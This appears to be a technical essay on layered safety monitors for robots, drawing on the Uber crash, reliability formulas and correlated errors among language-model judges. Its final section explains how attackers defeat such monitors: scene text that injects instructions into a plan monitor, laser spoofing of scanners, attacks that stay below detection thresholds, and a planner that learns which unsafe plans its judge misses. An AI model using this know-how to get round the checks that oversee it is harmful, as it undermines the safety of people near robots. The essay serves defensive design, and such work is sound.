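The wiring may already set an order of priority among the monitors that the designer didn't intend. On the laboratory robot, the independent monitor opens a relay that no other software can close, so its stop overrides every escape path, whatever the written order of priority. For the robot to leave a closed room while someone stands 2 m away, the independent monitor has to permit slow movement at that distance. The formula for the stopping distance allows up to 0.77 m/s at 2 m.

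### The layer that Uber switched off

Developers can also avoid a conflict by switching off one of the layers. Uber did this with its test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them, a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives two reasons in its crash report. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system should take priority if both sent braking commands.

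Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the real system might have done worse. The results are still strong evidence that the missing layer mattered.

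Uber's own system had an emergency response, but the company had deliberately delayed it. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It discarded her earlier movements with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

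By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the emergency, the impact speed would have been roughly 18 mph (28 km/h). This calculation ignores the time the brakes take to build up force and assumes that the pedestrian would still have been in the way when the slower car arrived.

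The operator was the remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calls this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

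Uber had solved both technical problems by the time it resumed testing nine months later. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking takes priority in which circumstances. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

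A builder who adds a second laser scanner to the laboratory robot should run both scanners together early enough to change one of them. If the builder discovers interference between them only just before the robot goes into service, the easiest solution will be to switch off the monitor.

### Two gates and the allocation of caution

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a division of labour that would prevent many of these conflicts. A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model, such as a language model. In this design, a set of monitors assesses what the robot perceives, plans and commands, and passes its risk assessments to two gates.

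The *decision gate* examines plans. It can approve a plan, send it back for replanning or ask the user what they meant. The *action gate* comes just before the motors and adjusts or blocks individual commands, wherever they come from. Every command has to pass through the action gate, so it has final control over movement. The decision gate is needed because a filter on speeds and distances cannot detect that handing over a knife is a bad idea.

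Masson describes an earlier drone design that divides the work similarly. A central program plans routes around known hazards, and each drone makes its own "reflex movements" to avoid unforeseen obstacles.

Kim and colleagues warn that if two gates each apply their strictest criterion independently, the caution accumulates until the robot can hardly do anything. Suppose the laboratory robot, which is 60 cm wide, meets a person 50 cm wide in a corridor 2.4 m wide. If both keep to the walls, the gap between them is 1.3 m, which is enough for a required clearance of 1 m. But if the camera software enlarges the person's outline by 30 cm to allow for measurement error, and the command filter adds another 20 cm for the same error, the robot needs 1.5 m and has to wait, even though each margin looked reasonable to the person who chose it.

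False alarms accumulate too. If three monitors each wrongly stop 5% of safe errands, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 14%.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose "conservatism allocation", which means giving each margin to the gate that can enforce it most precisely. The decision gate approves a plan on the condition that the action gate can keep the required distance. It rejects the plan or calls a person only if the action gate reports that it can't.

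For this to work, the monitors have to describe risks in a form the action gate can use. With only a single score such as "risk 0.7", the gate would have to make the robot move more cautiously everywhere. If the monitors instead mark the region of the floor where a person might be, the gate can slow the robot or change its path only near that region.

### A child near a hot pan

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze in the middle of the kitchen, still holding the pan.

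When the two gates are coordinated, the monitors represent the burn hazard as a zone that moves with the child and that the robot must not enter. The action gate keeps the pan 1.0 m from the child, instead of the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision. It also slows the robot and directs it to put the pan down in a more distant spot. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain the 1.0 m distance.

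The example is illustrative. Kim and colleagues did not run it as an experiment or derive the two distances from data on burns or children's movements.

Putting the laboratory robot in the kitchen shows what the larger distance would require. If the child walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to start stopping earlier so that the full clearance remains when it comes to rest:

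| Robot's speed | Starts to stop, 0.3 m clearance | Starts to stop, 1.0 m clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1.42 m | 2.12 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 3.50 m | 4.20 m |

The clearance lasts only if the child stops as well. A child who keeps walking covers the last metre in about 0.6 seconds, and the robot is too slow to back away in time. The action gate then has to report that it can't maintain the distance, the decision gate rejects the plan, and the robot again stands still holding a hot pan. Coordinating the gates makes this outcome rarer but doesn't rule it out. The designer still needs a final intervention for a robot with a dangerous load, such as holding the pan over its own base, away from the child, and calling out a warning.

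The decision gate may also be slow because it may need a large model to interpret the scene. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate apply extra caution while it waits for the decision. If the laboratory robot slows to 0.4 m/s during the 5.8 seconds a judge takes to respond, it travels about 2.3 m instead of 7 m.

### Training safety into the model instead

Kim and colleagues discuss the rival view that developers should train safe behaviour into the robot's model instead of relying on separate gates. Training on human feedback or written principles can change a model's behaviour substantially. Some researchers also want to make safety a goal from the earliest stage of training, so that it shapes how the model represents the world.

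The hot pan example is a good argument for this view. A model that understood burns well might wait at the stove until the child had left, or choose another route at the start, so no gate would have to intervene halfway. Such a model could also handle hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, and fewer layers could contradict one another.

Kim and colleagues reply that even a well-trained model can fail in a situation unlike its training data, and training adds nothing outside the model to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. They also argue against training one large guardrail to cover everything, because catastrophic failures are rare in real-world data and the guardrail would have few examples to learn from.

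This is a convincing argument against relying on training alone. The CAPSafe tests also support it, because models that recognised nearly all dangerous single actions still wrote many plans that contained hazards. But Kim and colleagues base the claim in their title, that modular guardrails are *necessary*, on an argument about types of failure, and they present no measurements of robots with and without the two gates. They also concede that a guardrail that uses a foundation model may share training data with the model it checks and make the same mistakes.

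A developer can do both, and the gates can help with the training. Kim and colleagues suggest that planners learn to avoid proposals that the gates repeatedly reject. This would reduce sudden stops, which carry their own risks. If the decision gate is a learned judge, though, the planner may also learn which unsafe plans the judge fails to detect. The developer should therefore test the planner with a different judge from the one used in training.

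### Starting again after a stop

A robot that has stopped safely must eventually resume work. SafeGate takes the strictest approach by halting the robot permanently. This is easy to verify, but someone has to attend to the robot after even a trivial violation.

At the other extreme, the monitor can correct a brief problem and let the robot carry on. Masson describes a design by Bloem and colleagues (2015) in which the monitor may correct the controller's output for a set number of steps, changing it as little as possible. If another violation occurs during those steps, the monitor no longer tries to preserve the controller's behaviour and enforces only the safety rules.

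The automated delivery van in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) has five modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote driving, driving by someone on board, and emergency stop. The monitor triggers an emergency stop if an obstacle enters a zone around the van or if the camera image is too blurred. Only a safety driver can end the stop, by choosing one of the other modes. A control centre must take over the rights to a van before its staff can choose the van's mode, which helps prevent contradictory orders from two centres.

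Their delivery scenario includes three emergency stops, and each needs a different solution:

- The road narrows, and its edges fall inside the zone. The remote driver switches to limited autonomy, in which the van drives more slowly with a smaller zone.
- Children run into the road after a ball. The remote driver waits until they have left, then switches back to full autonomy.
- Leaves cover the front camera. Nobody can fix this remotely, so the driver asks the postman to remove them.

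Aniculaesei and colleagues tested parts of this scenario with a model car and a full-size vehicle. They tuned the full-size vehicle to stop at least 1 m before a stationary obstacle when driving at about 5 to 20 km/h. They didn't run the whole scenario on the test track or measure how often a remote driver restarts a vehicle too early.

Limited autonomy is the mode that people are most likely to misuse, because shrinking the zone gets a blocked vehicle moving again. The zone should therefore shrink only as far as the lower speed justifies. When the laboratory robot slows from 1.2 to 0.4 m/s, the distance it keeps from approaching people can drop from 3.20 m to 1.12 m, but people should not be able to reduce it further to save time.

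The builder can set a separate condition for each type of stop on the laboratory robot:

| Reason for the stop | Condition for restarting | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| A person was in the way | The path has been clear for three seconds | The monitor |
| The judge's approval expired | The judge has approved the rest of the plan | The plan monitor |
| The scanner gave implausible distances | It measures a known wall correctly after cleaning | A technician |
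| The robot stopped three times in the same place | Somebody has found the cause | Laboratory staff |
| The robot touched a person | Nobody is against or under the robot | Someone standing next to it |

Once the condition is met, the robot should stay still until a new command has passed through the monitors. The main controller may have kept sending commands during the stop, and the last one could still be "drive at 1.2 m/s", so the motor controller should discard old commands and start from zero when the relay closes.

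## Calculating how much protection the layers give together

The laboratory robot now has three monitors. A separate board with its own laser scanner can cut the drive power, a ROS program checks commands against the map and the position of the arm, and a plan monitor combines written rules with a learned judge. To work out how well they protect people, the builder can go through the hazards one by one and ask which monitors would detect each hazard early enough to prevent harm:

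| Hazard | Independent monitor | In-channel monitor | Plan monitor | Layers that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person 5 m away walks towards the robot | In time | In time | Too late | 2 |
| Somebody has closed the cold store | Not detected | In time, if the map shows it | In time, if the map shows it | 2 |
| The arm extends while the robot is driving | Not detected | In time | Not detected | 1 |
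| A glass door blocks the corridor | Not detected | In time, if the map shows it | Not detected | 1 |
| An errand puts dry ice in a sealed flask | Not detected | Not detected | In time, if the judge is right | 1 |
| Nobody has reported a film of solvent on the floor | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | 0 |

In the first row, the person and the robot meet within 1.8 seconds at top speed, and a large model may take longer than that to give one verdict.

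The robot's safety depends much more on how many monitors cover each hazard than on how many monitors it has in total. Here, half of the hazards have one monitor each, and the solvent has none. A fourth monitor that detects approaching people would improve only the first row.

Even the last column can overstate the protection. Two monitors cover the closed cold store, but both use the same map, so if nobody marks the closure on it, both will let the robot in.

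Kim and colleagues describe how people adapt to robots, a hazard that is easy to leave out of such a table. For example, a coworker who has learned that the robot always stops may begin to step in front of it. Kim and colleagues note that software can model people's trust and intentions, but such software cannot by itself prevent an unsafe movement.

### Why the probabilities do not multiply

Suppose two layers protect against the same hazard. A demand is an occasion when that protection is needed, and a layer's probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which it fails. If each layer fails on 1% of demands and their failures are statistically independent, both fail on 0.01% of demands. Without independence, multiplying the two probabilities can give the wrong answer.

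That is right only if one layer is no more likely to fail when the other fails. But some demands are harder than others for both layers. For instance, somebody kneeling behind a trolley is harder for both a laser scanner and a camera to detect than somebody standing in the open.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the correct formula, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

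*P*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two layers' average probabilities of failure. The difficulty *θ* is the probability that a layer fails on a given demand, so it varies from demand to demand. The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that 90% of demands are easy and 10% are hard, and that the layers fail independently once we know which type of demand it is:

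| Type of demand | Share of demands | Each layer fails | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 1.09% | 0.10% |

Multiplying 1.09% by itself gives 0.012%, so a builder who did this would expect both layers to fail on 1 in 8,400 demands. The true figure is over eight times higher because of the covariance of 0.088%. The second layer is still worth having, because it reduces failures from about 1 in 92 demands to 1 in 1,000.

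The covariance can also be negative. If a different 10% of demands were hard for each layer, with no overlap, both layers would fail together on only 0.002% of demands, or 1 in 48,000. For example, a laser scanner often misses glass, while an ultrasonic sensor detects glass but may miss soft clothing. A second sensor chosen for its performance on the demands where the first one often fails can therefore add more protection than one chosen for its average accuracy.

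Builders seldom know the covariance. Littlewood and Rushby say it is hard to estimate, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Having a different programmer write each layer is an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes. In the late 1970s, some computer scientists proposed running several separately written versions of the same program and using the output that most of them agreed on, a method called N-version programming. The very high reliability they expected depended on the versions failing independently.

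Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, extensively tested program.

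Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026).

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Shared teaching does not explain the pattern, because the shared faults the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities. They did not blame the specification either, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment.

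### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had used a small problem, a casual development process and too little testing. They also said their own study at UCLA, with six programs in six languages, had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates, and that the six-language study had not tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but faults in quite different parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input, and such coinciding failures defeat a voting system. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the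 programmers less freedom to differ.

The strongest reply came from a separate experiment, in which a NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that experience with hardware is a poor guide because physical parts often wear out independently, whereas a design fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it.

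The critics were right that redundancy can help, and Knight and Leveson never denied it. Three of their programs voting together failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, about one eighteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate calculated from their individual failure rates would have been about 0.0001%. The students who wrote the programs were mostly inexperienced, and nobody can say how far the exact numbers apply to professional software.

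### The same experiment with AI programmers

A builder today might ask two AI coding agents from different companies to write the two monitors. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with such agents, using the original specification. The agents wrote 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests.

Of these 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. The correlation remained even when the programs were written in different languages or by different companies' agents. Many of the programs had the same geometrical fault. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains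 them.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed. They see this as strong evidence for N-version programming, but most of the gain came from outvoting rare bad programs, the worst of which failed 10,469 times. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups of three, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

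For the laboratory robot, the hazard list is the equivalent of the specification. Two teams or agents that work from the same list will both leave out the film of solvent.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which one of them had helped assess. Either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The first runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. Its target was to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The second is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe that it has no design faults.

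Let *f* be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and *q* the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible demand would defeat it. Then

*P*(both fail) ≤ *fq*

The argument has three steps:

- If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail.
- If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does. The system then fails only when the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
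- Whether the simple channel contains a fault was settled before the demand arrived, so it has no bearing on whether the complex channel fails on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The last step would not work if *q* were the simple channel's probability of failure, because the same hard demand could make both channels fail.

In reality, assessors don't know *f* and *q* exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the complex channel fails in a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, the simple channel's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, *C*, and assume that both channels certainly fail if one of these doubts is justified:

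*P*(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*)*fq*

In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, *f* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 100. The total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from *C*. If *f* and *q* both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. British nuclear assessors recommend against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause failures, in which one fault or circumstance defeats several layers at once.

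To support a claim of perfection, the channel must be very simple or thoroughly formally verified, and preferably both. If a final test reveals a single failure, the claim is void and the developers must replace the channel. Even a valid proof isn't enough, because the specification may be wrong. The laboratory robot's independent monitor could be a candidate because it only compares distances and speeds with thresholds, but the learned judge is ruled out because it is already known to make mistakes.

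### Later and more cautious versions

The term *C* may overstate the risk, so Littlewood and Povyakalo proposed another way to deal with linked doubts, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that *f* is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *q* is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. They don't need to know how their two doubts are related, but they get only a level of confidence, not a probability of failure.

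Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, note that successful tests may do little to show that a channel is perfect, because a channel with a very rare fault would pass them too. If an assessor's assumptions are cautious enough, even an unlimited number of successful tests would not raise their confidence that the channel is perfect.

They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a probability of failure below some tiny value *ε*. If *q* is now the probability that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

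*P*(both fail) ≤ *ε*(1 − *q*) + *fq*

For a reactor that needs its protection twice a year for 50 years, an *ε* of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. If the laboratory robot has to stop for a person 20 times a day, 250 days a year, it will face 50,000 demands in ten years, and it will need an *ε* of 1 in 5 million for the same 99% chance.

### What shared parts cost

A robot's main controller can cause a hazard at any time, so Littlewood and Rushby use rates for a system in which a simple monitor watches a complex controller. If *F* is the rate at which the controller breaks a safety rule, and *M* the rate at which shared parts cause a violation that the monitor misses, then the rate of unprevented violations is at most

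*M* + *Fq*

Suppose the laboratory robot's controller breaks a rule once in 1,000 hours. With invented values for the other two quantities, the formula gives:

| Design | Failures from shared parts | Chance that the monitor is imperfect | Average time between unprevented violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 1,000 hours |
| Monitor on the controller's scanner | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | At least 9,100 hours |
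| The same, with better verification | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | At least 9,900 hours |
| Monitor with its own scanner | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 1 in 100 | At least 91,000 hours |

Better verification hardly helps while the monitor shares a scanner with the controller. Giving the monitor its own scanner improves the result tenfold, which is the numerical argument for physically separating an independent monitor from the controller.

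Shared maps can be worse than shared scanners. If staff close a room once a week and forget to mark one closure in ten, the map will be wrong about five times a year. The planner, the in-channel monitor and the plan monitor will then all treat a closed room as open, however carefully their builders have verified them. A barrier that the independent monitor's scanner can detect would add a layer that doesn't depend on the map.

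Most failures caused by shared middleware are easier to handle. If ROS stops delivering messages, the in-channel monitor and the plan monitor fail together, but the independent monitor can still cut the power.

The formula also assumes that the monitor checks the right thing. Littlewood and Rushby warn that a measurement is often an imperfect sign of the hazard, and may be a better sign in some situations than others. A perfect program that compares laser distances with a threshold will still let the robot drive into a glass door. The builder has to count such cases separately, as failures of the sensor and the rule.

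### Correlated errors in foundation models

If the planner and the judge are both foundation models, the builder cannot simply list the parts they share, because the overlap is in their training data and methods. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure this dependence, and several studies have measured it outside robotics.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, *φ*, into an effective number of independent votes:

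*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

With *k* = 9 models and *φ* = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. The answers counted as correct were those chosen by the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. However, the result was similar in a test where models chose the better of two responses.

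The correlation between pairs of models can still understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%. A few wrong answer keys could explain part of the gap. If a robot has several model-based checks, its builder should therefore count how often all of them miss the same hazard, instead of estimating that rate from pairs.

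Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, even if they come from different companies.

Models that interpret pictures also share errors, which matters more for a robot. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on questions about photographs. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, both got 32% to 37% wrong. When both were wrong, they made the same type of mistake in up to 71% to 76% of cases. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes examples of three separately trained models confidently giving the same wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. A planner and a judge could likewise both assume a flask contains water, because most flasks do, although the camera image shows dry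 ice.

To see what such a correlation would cost, suppose the laboratory robot has two learned judges, and either can stop a plan. Each misses 13% of unsafe plans and stops 13% of safe ones, roughly the rates of the larger PlanGuard:

| Judges | Unsafe plans missed | Safe plans stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13% | 13% |
| Two, with independent errors | 1.7% | 24% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.391 | 6.1% | 20% |

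With correlated errors, the second judge catches only about half of the unsafe plans that the first one misses. Nobody has measured this correlation for judges of robot plans, so Kohli's value is only a stand-in. The real correlation could be higher for two versions of the same model.

A different kind of check would probably add more protection than a second judge would. A written rule about dry ice and closed containers covers only one hazard, but it doesn't depend on what a model has learned.

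### False alarms add up

When any layer can stop the robot, false alarms accumulate, as in the earlier example of three monitors that each wrongly stop 5% of safe errands. The table below also counts missed hazards, supposing that each layer misses 10% of them and that false alarms are independent. The third column assumes that 2% of hazards escape every layer, like the film of solvent:

| Layers | Hazards missed, all errors independent | Hazards missed, 2% escape every layer | Safe errands stopped |
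|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

Additional layers soon do little to reduce misses, but they keep adding false alarms. If 1 errand in 100 is hazardous, a third layer catches an average of 0.6 more hazards per 10,000 errands and needlessly stops about 450 more safe errands. This tradeoff gets worse as hazards become rarer, as it does for a single learned judge.

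Littlewood and Rushby include needless interventions in their calculation of risk. For a monitored system, the risk per hour is at most

*c*₁(*M*₁ + *Fq*₁) + *c*₂(*M*₂ + *Gq*₂)

The first half covers missed violations, each of which has cost *c*₁. The second half covers needless interventions, each of which has cost *c*₂. *M*₂ is the rate of needless interventions caused by shared parts, *q*₂ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it intervene needlessly, and *G* is how often it would do so if it had that fault. The total risk is the sum of the two halves, so a monitor that prevents accidents of one kind can still increase the total.

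Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *q*₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million if needless interventions are dangerous. Extensive testing could show that *G* is small, in which case 1 in 1,000 might be enough. A needless stop in an empty corridor delays the laboratory robot by a minute, but stopping while it holds something hot over a colleague's hands could cause an injury.

A false alarm from a monitor can be dangerous. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled and rolled violently. One of its monitors was designed to treat any roll rate above 40° per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor reset part of the electronics as specified, which blanked the pilots' main displays for a while during the recovery.

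A common way to reduce false alarms is to stop the robot only when at least two monitors raise an alarm. If three independent layers have the error rates in the table, this rule stops only 0.7% of safe errands and lets 2.8% of hazards through. But it achieves these rates only if all three layers can detect the hazard. In the first table of this section, only the plan monitor detects the dry ice in the sealed flask, so the rule would not stop the robot.

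Something similar happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate device detected the low level and generated a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer blocked such warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The investigators recommended that the separate device should always be able to trigger the warning.

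## Protecting the monitors from attack

The calculations so far assume that nobody is trying to make the monitors fail. In the example with easy and hard demands, two layers failed together on only 1 in 1,000 demands because most demands were easy. An attacker can present only hard demands, which raises the rate to 1 in 100. Over 100 such attempts, the chance of at least one joint failure is about 63%. If one demand always defeats both layers, the attacker only has to find it, however rarely it would occur by accident.

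An attacker can also target whatever the layers share. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes drones that check their satellite positions against each other. False signals that shift every drone by the same amount leave the distances between them unchanged, so these checks detect nothing. A random fault would rarely shift every drone equally. Giving some of the drones an absolute reference cut the position error of the others from about 10.1 m to 0.39 m.

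A security analysis therefore starts with an attacker model, which states what the attacker can reach, knows and wants. A visitor who talks to the laboratory robot, a contractor on the building's Wi-Fi and a software supplier can each reach different parts of it:

| What the attacker can influence | Monitors affected | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and text in the scene | A plan monitor whose model receives them | Written rules and the independent monitor |
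| Sensor readings | Every monitor that uses the sensor, including an independent one | A sensor that works on a different principle |
| Messages between components | In-channel and plan monitors | An independent monitor with its own wiring |
| Software updates | Every monitor that accepts the update | A monitor that gets its updates separately |
| A monitor's own settings | That monitor | Monitors with other passwords, or with no network connection |

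### Requests and text in the scene

RoboGuard, which stopped most jailbreaks in its tests, does not show the user's request to the model that writes its safety formulas. The laboratory robot's builder can do the same by giving the plan monitor the plan, the map and the rules, but not the conversation that produced the plan. If the camera software copies the wording of signs into the map, somebody can still attack the monitor by taping instructions for it to the cold-store door. It would be safer for the map to record only that a sign of a known type is there.

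Some harmful requests look ordinary. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety filters that edit commands, including some based on control barrier functions. In their scenario, a humanoid robot serves several people, and one of them adds an errand before the robot has finished another. Each errand is safe on its own, but the added one can leave the robot stuck, or leave its arm moving so that the filter cannot prevent a collision. They found such cases for all seven filters in simulation and reproduced one for each filter on a real Unitree G1.

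These filters consider only the current step. One of their settings determines how quickly the robot must move away from an obstacle. In the case examined most closely, the setting was too low to turn a fast-moving arm in time, but at much higher values the filter found no command the arm could carry out. Only a narrow range of values worked, and that range varies with the task and the obstacles.

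A series of honest requests could cause the same failure by chance. In scenarios already known to be vulnerable, 35% of randomly chosen extra goals made the robot fail. Bao and colleagues don't know how common vulnerable scenarios are, and they assume the attacker knows the filter and all its settings.

One proposed fix is to forbid new errands in the middle of a schedule. The black-box Simplex design would address the cause more directly, because it accepts a step only if a safe sequence of commands can follow. A plan monitor would probably miss the problem, since a plan doesn't usually specify how fast the arm swings.

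### Deceived sensors

Even if a monitor has its own scanner, an attacker can interfere with it by shining another laser at the scanner. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the most effective published method removes almost all measured points across 80° of the scanner's view. The laboratory robot's monitor must start reacting to an approaching person at 3.20 m. At that distance, 80° spans 5.4 m, more than twice the width of the 2.4 m corridor. A second scanner of the same type, facing the same way, could lose the same view. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that mirrors alone can make objects appear or vanish.

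Physical separation does not help against an attack that makes a scanner record a false measurement. A digital signature does not help either, because the scanner would sign the false measurement like any other. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes two types of defence, authenticating the signal and checking for inconsistencies. Authentication suits satellite navigation, where the transmitter can sign what it sends. With a scanner, the builder has to rely mainly on checking for inconsistencies.

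*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) compares the position calculated from laser scans with the movement measured by inertial and wheel sensors, which a laser cannot affect. If the directions or speeds differ too much, the system discards the laser position and navigates by the other sensors until the attack ends. It detected false positions with over 90% accuracy, but most alarms could still be false because attacks are rare, as with the learned judges. The check also protects only the robot's position, and wheel sensors cannot detect a person whom the scanner has lost.

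The builder could add an ultrasonic sensor to the laboratory robot to detect people, but would then need a rule for when the sensors disagree. If the robot stops when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to deceive both to cause a collision but only one to stop the robot. If it stops only when both report an obstacle, deceiving one is enough to cause a collision, and stopping the robot requires deceiving both. The first rule is better near people. It will cause some needless stops even without an attacker, because glass doors and mirrors also make sensors disagree.

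An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that such an attacker may make smaller changes that look nearly normal but still influence which robot does which task. The builder should therefore add the tolerated error to the safety margin. If the position check tolerates 20 cm, the warning states for the closed cold store should begin 116 cm before the door instead of 96 cm.

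### Authenticated messages and access rules

ROS 2 can authenticate programs, encrypt their messages and restrict which ones may publish or subscribe to each topic. But these protections are off by default, as Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz (2024) point out in *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2*. Even when they are on, a program with missing or incorrect security files can still run unless the builder selects strict mode. In a survey cited by *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), 73% of participants from the ROS community thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots.

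The builder can use ROS 2's access rules to make the motor driver accept speed commands only from the in-channel monitor. The first version of ROS had no built-in security, but ROSRV could enforce access rules on the messages it intercepted.

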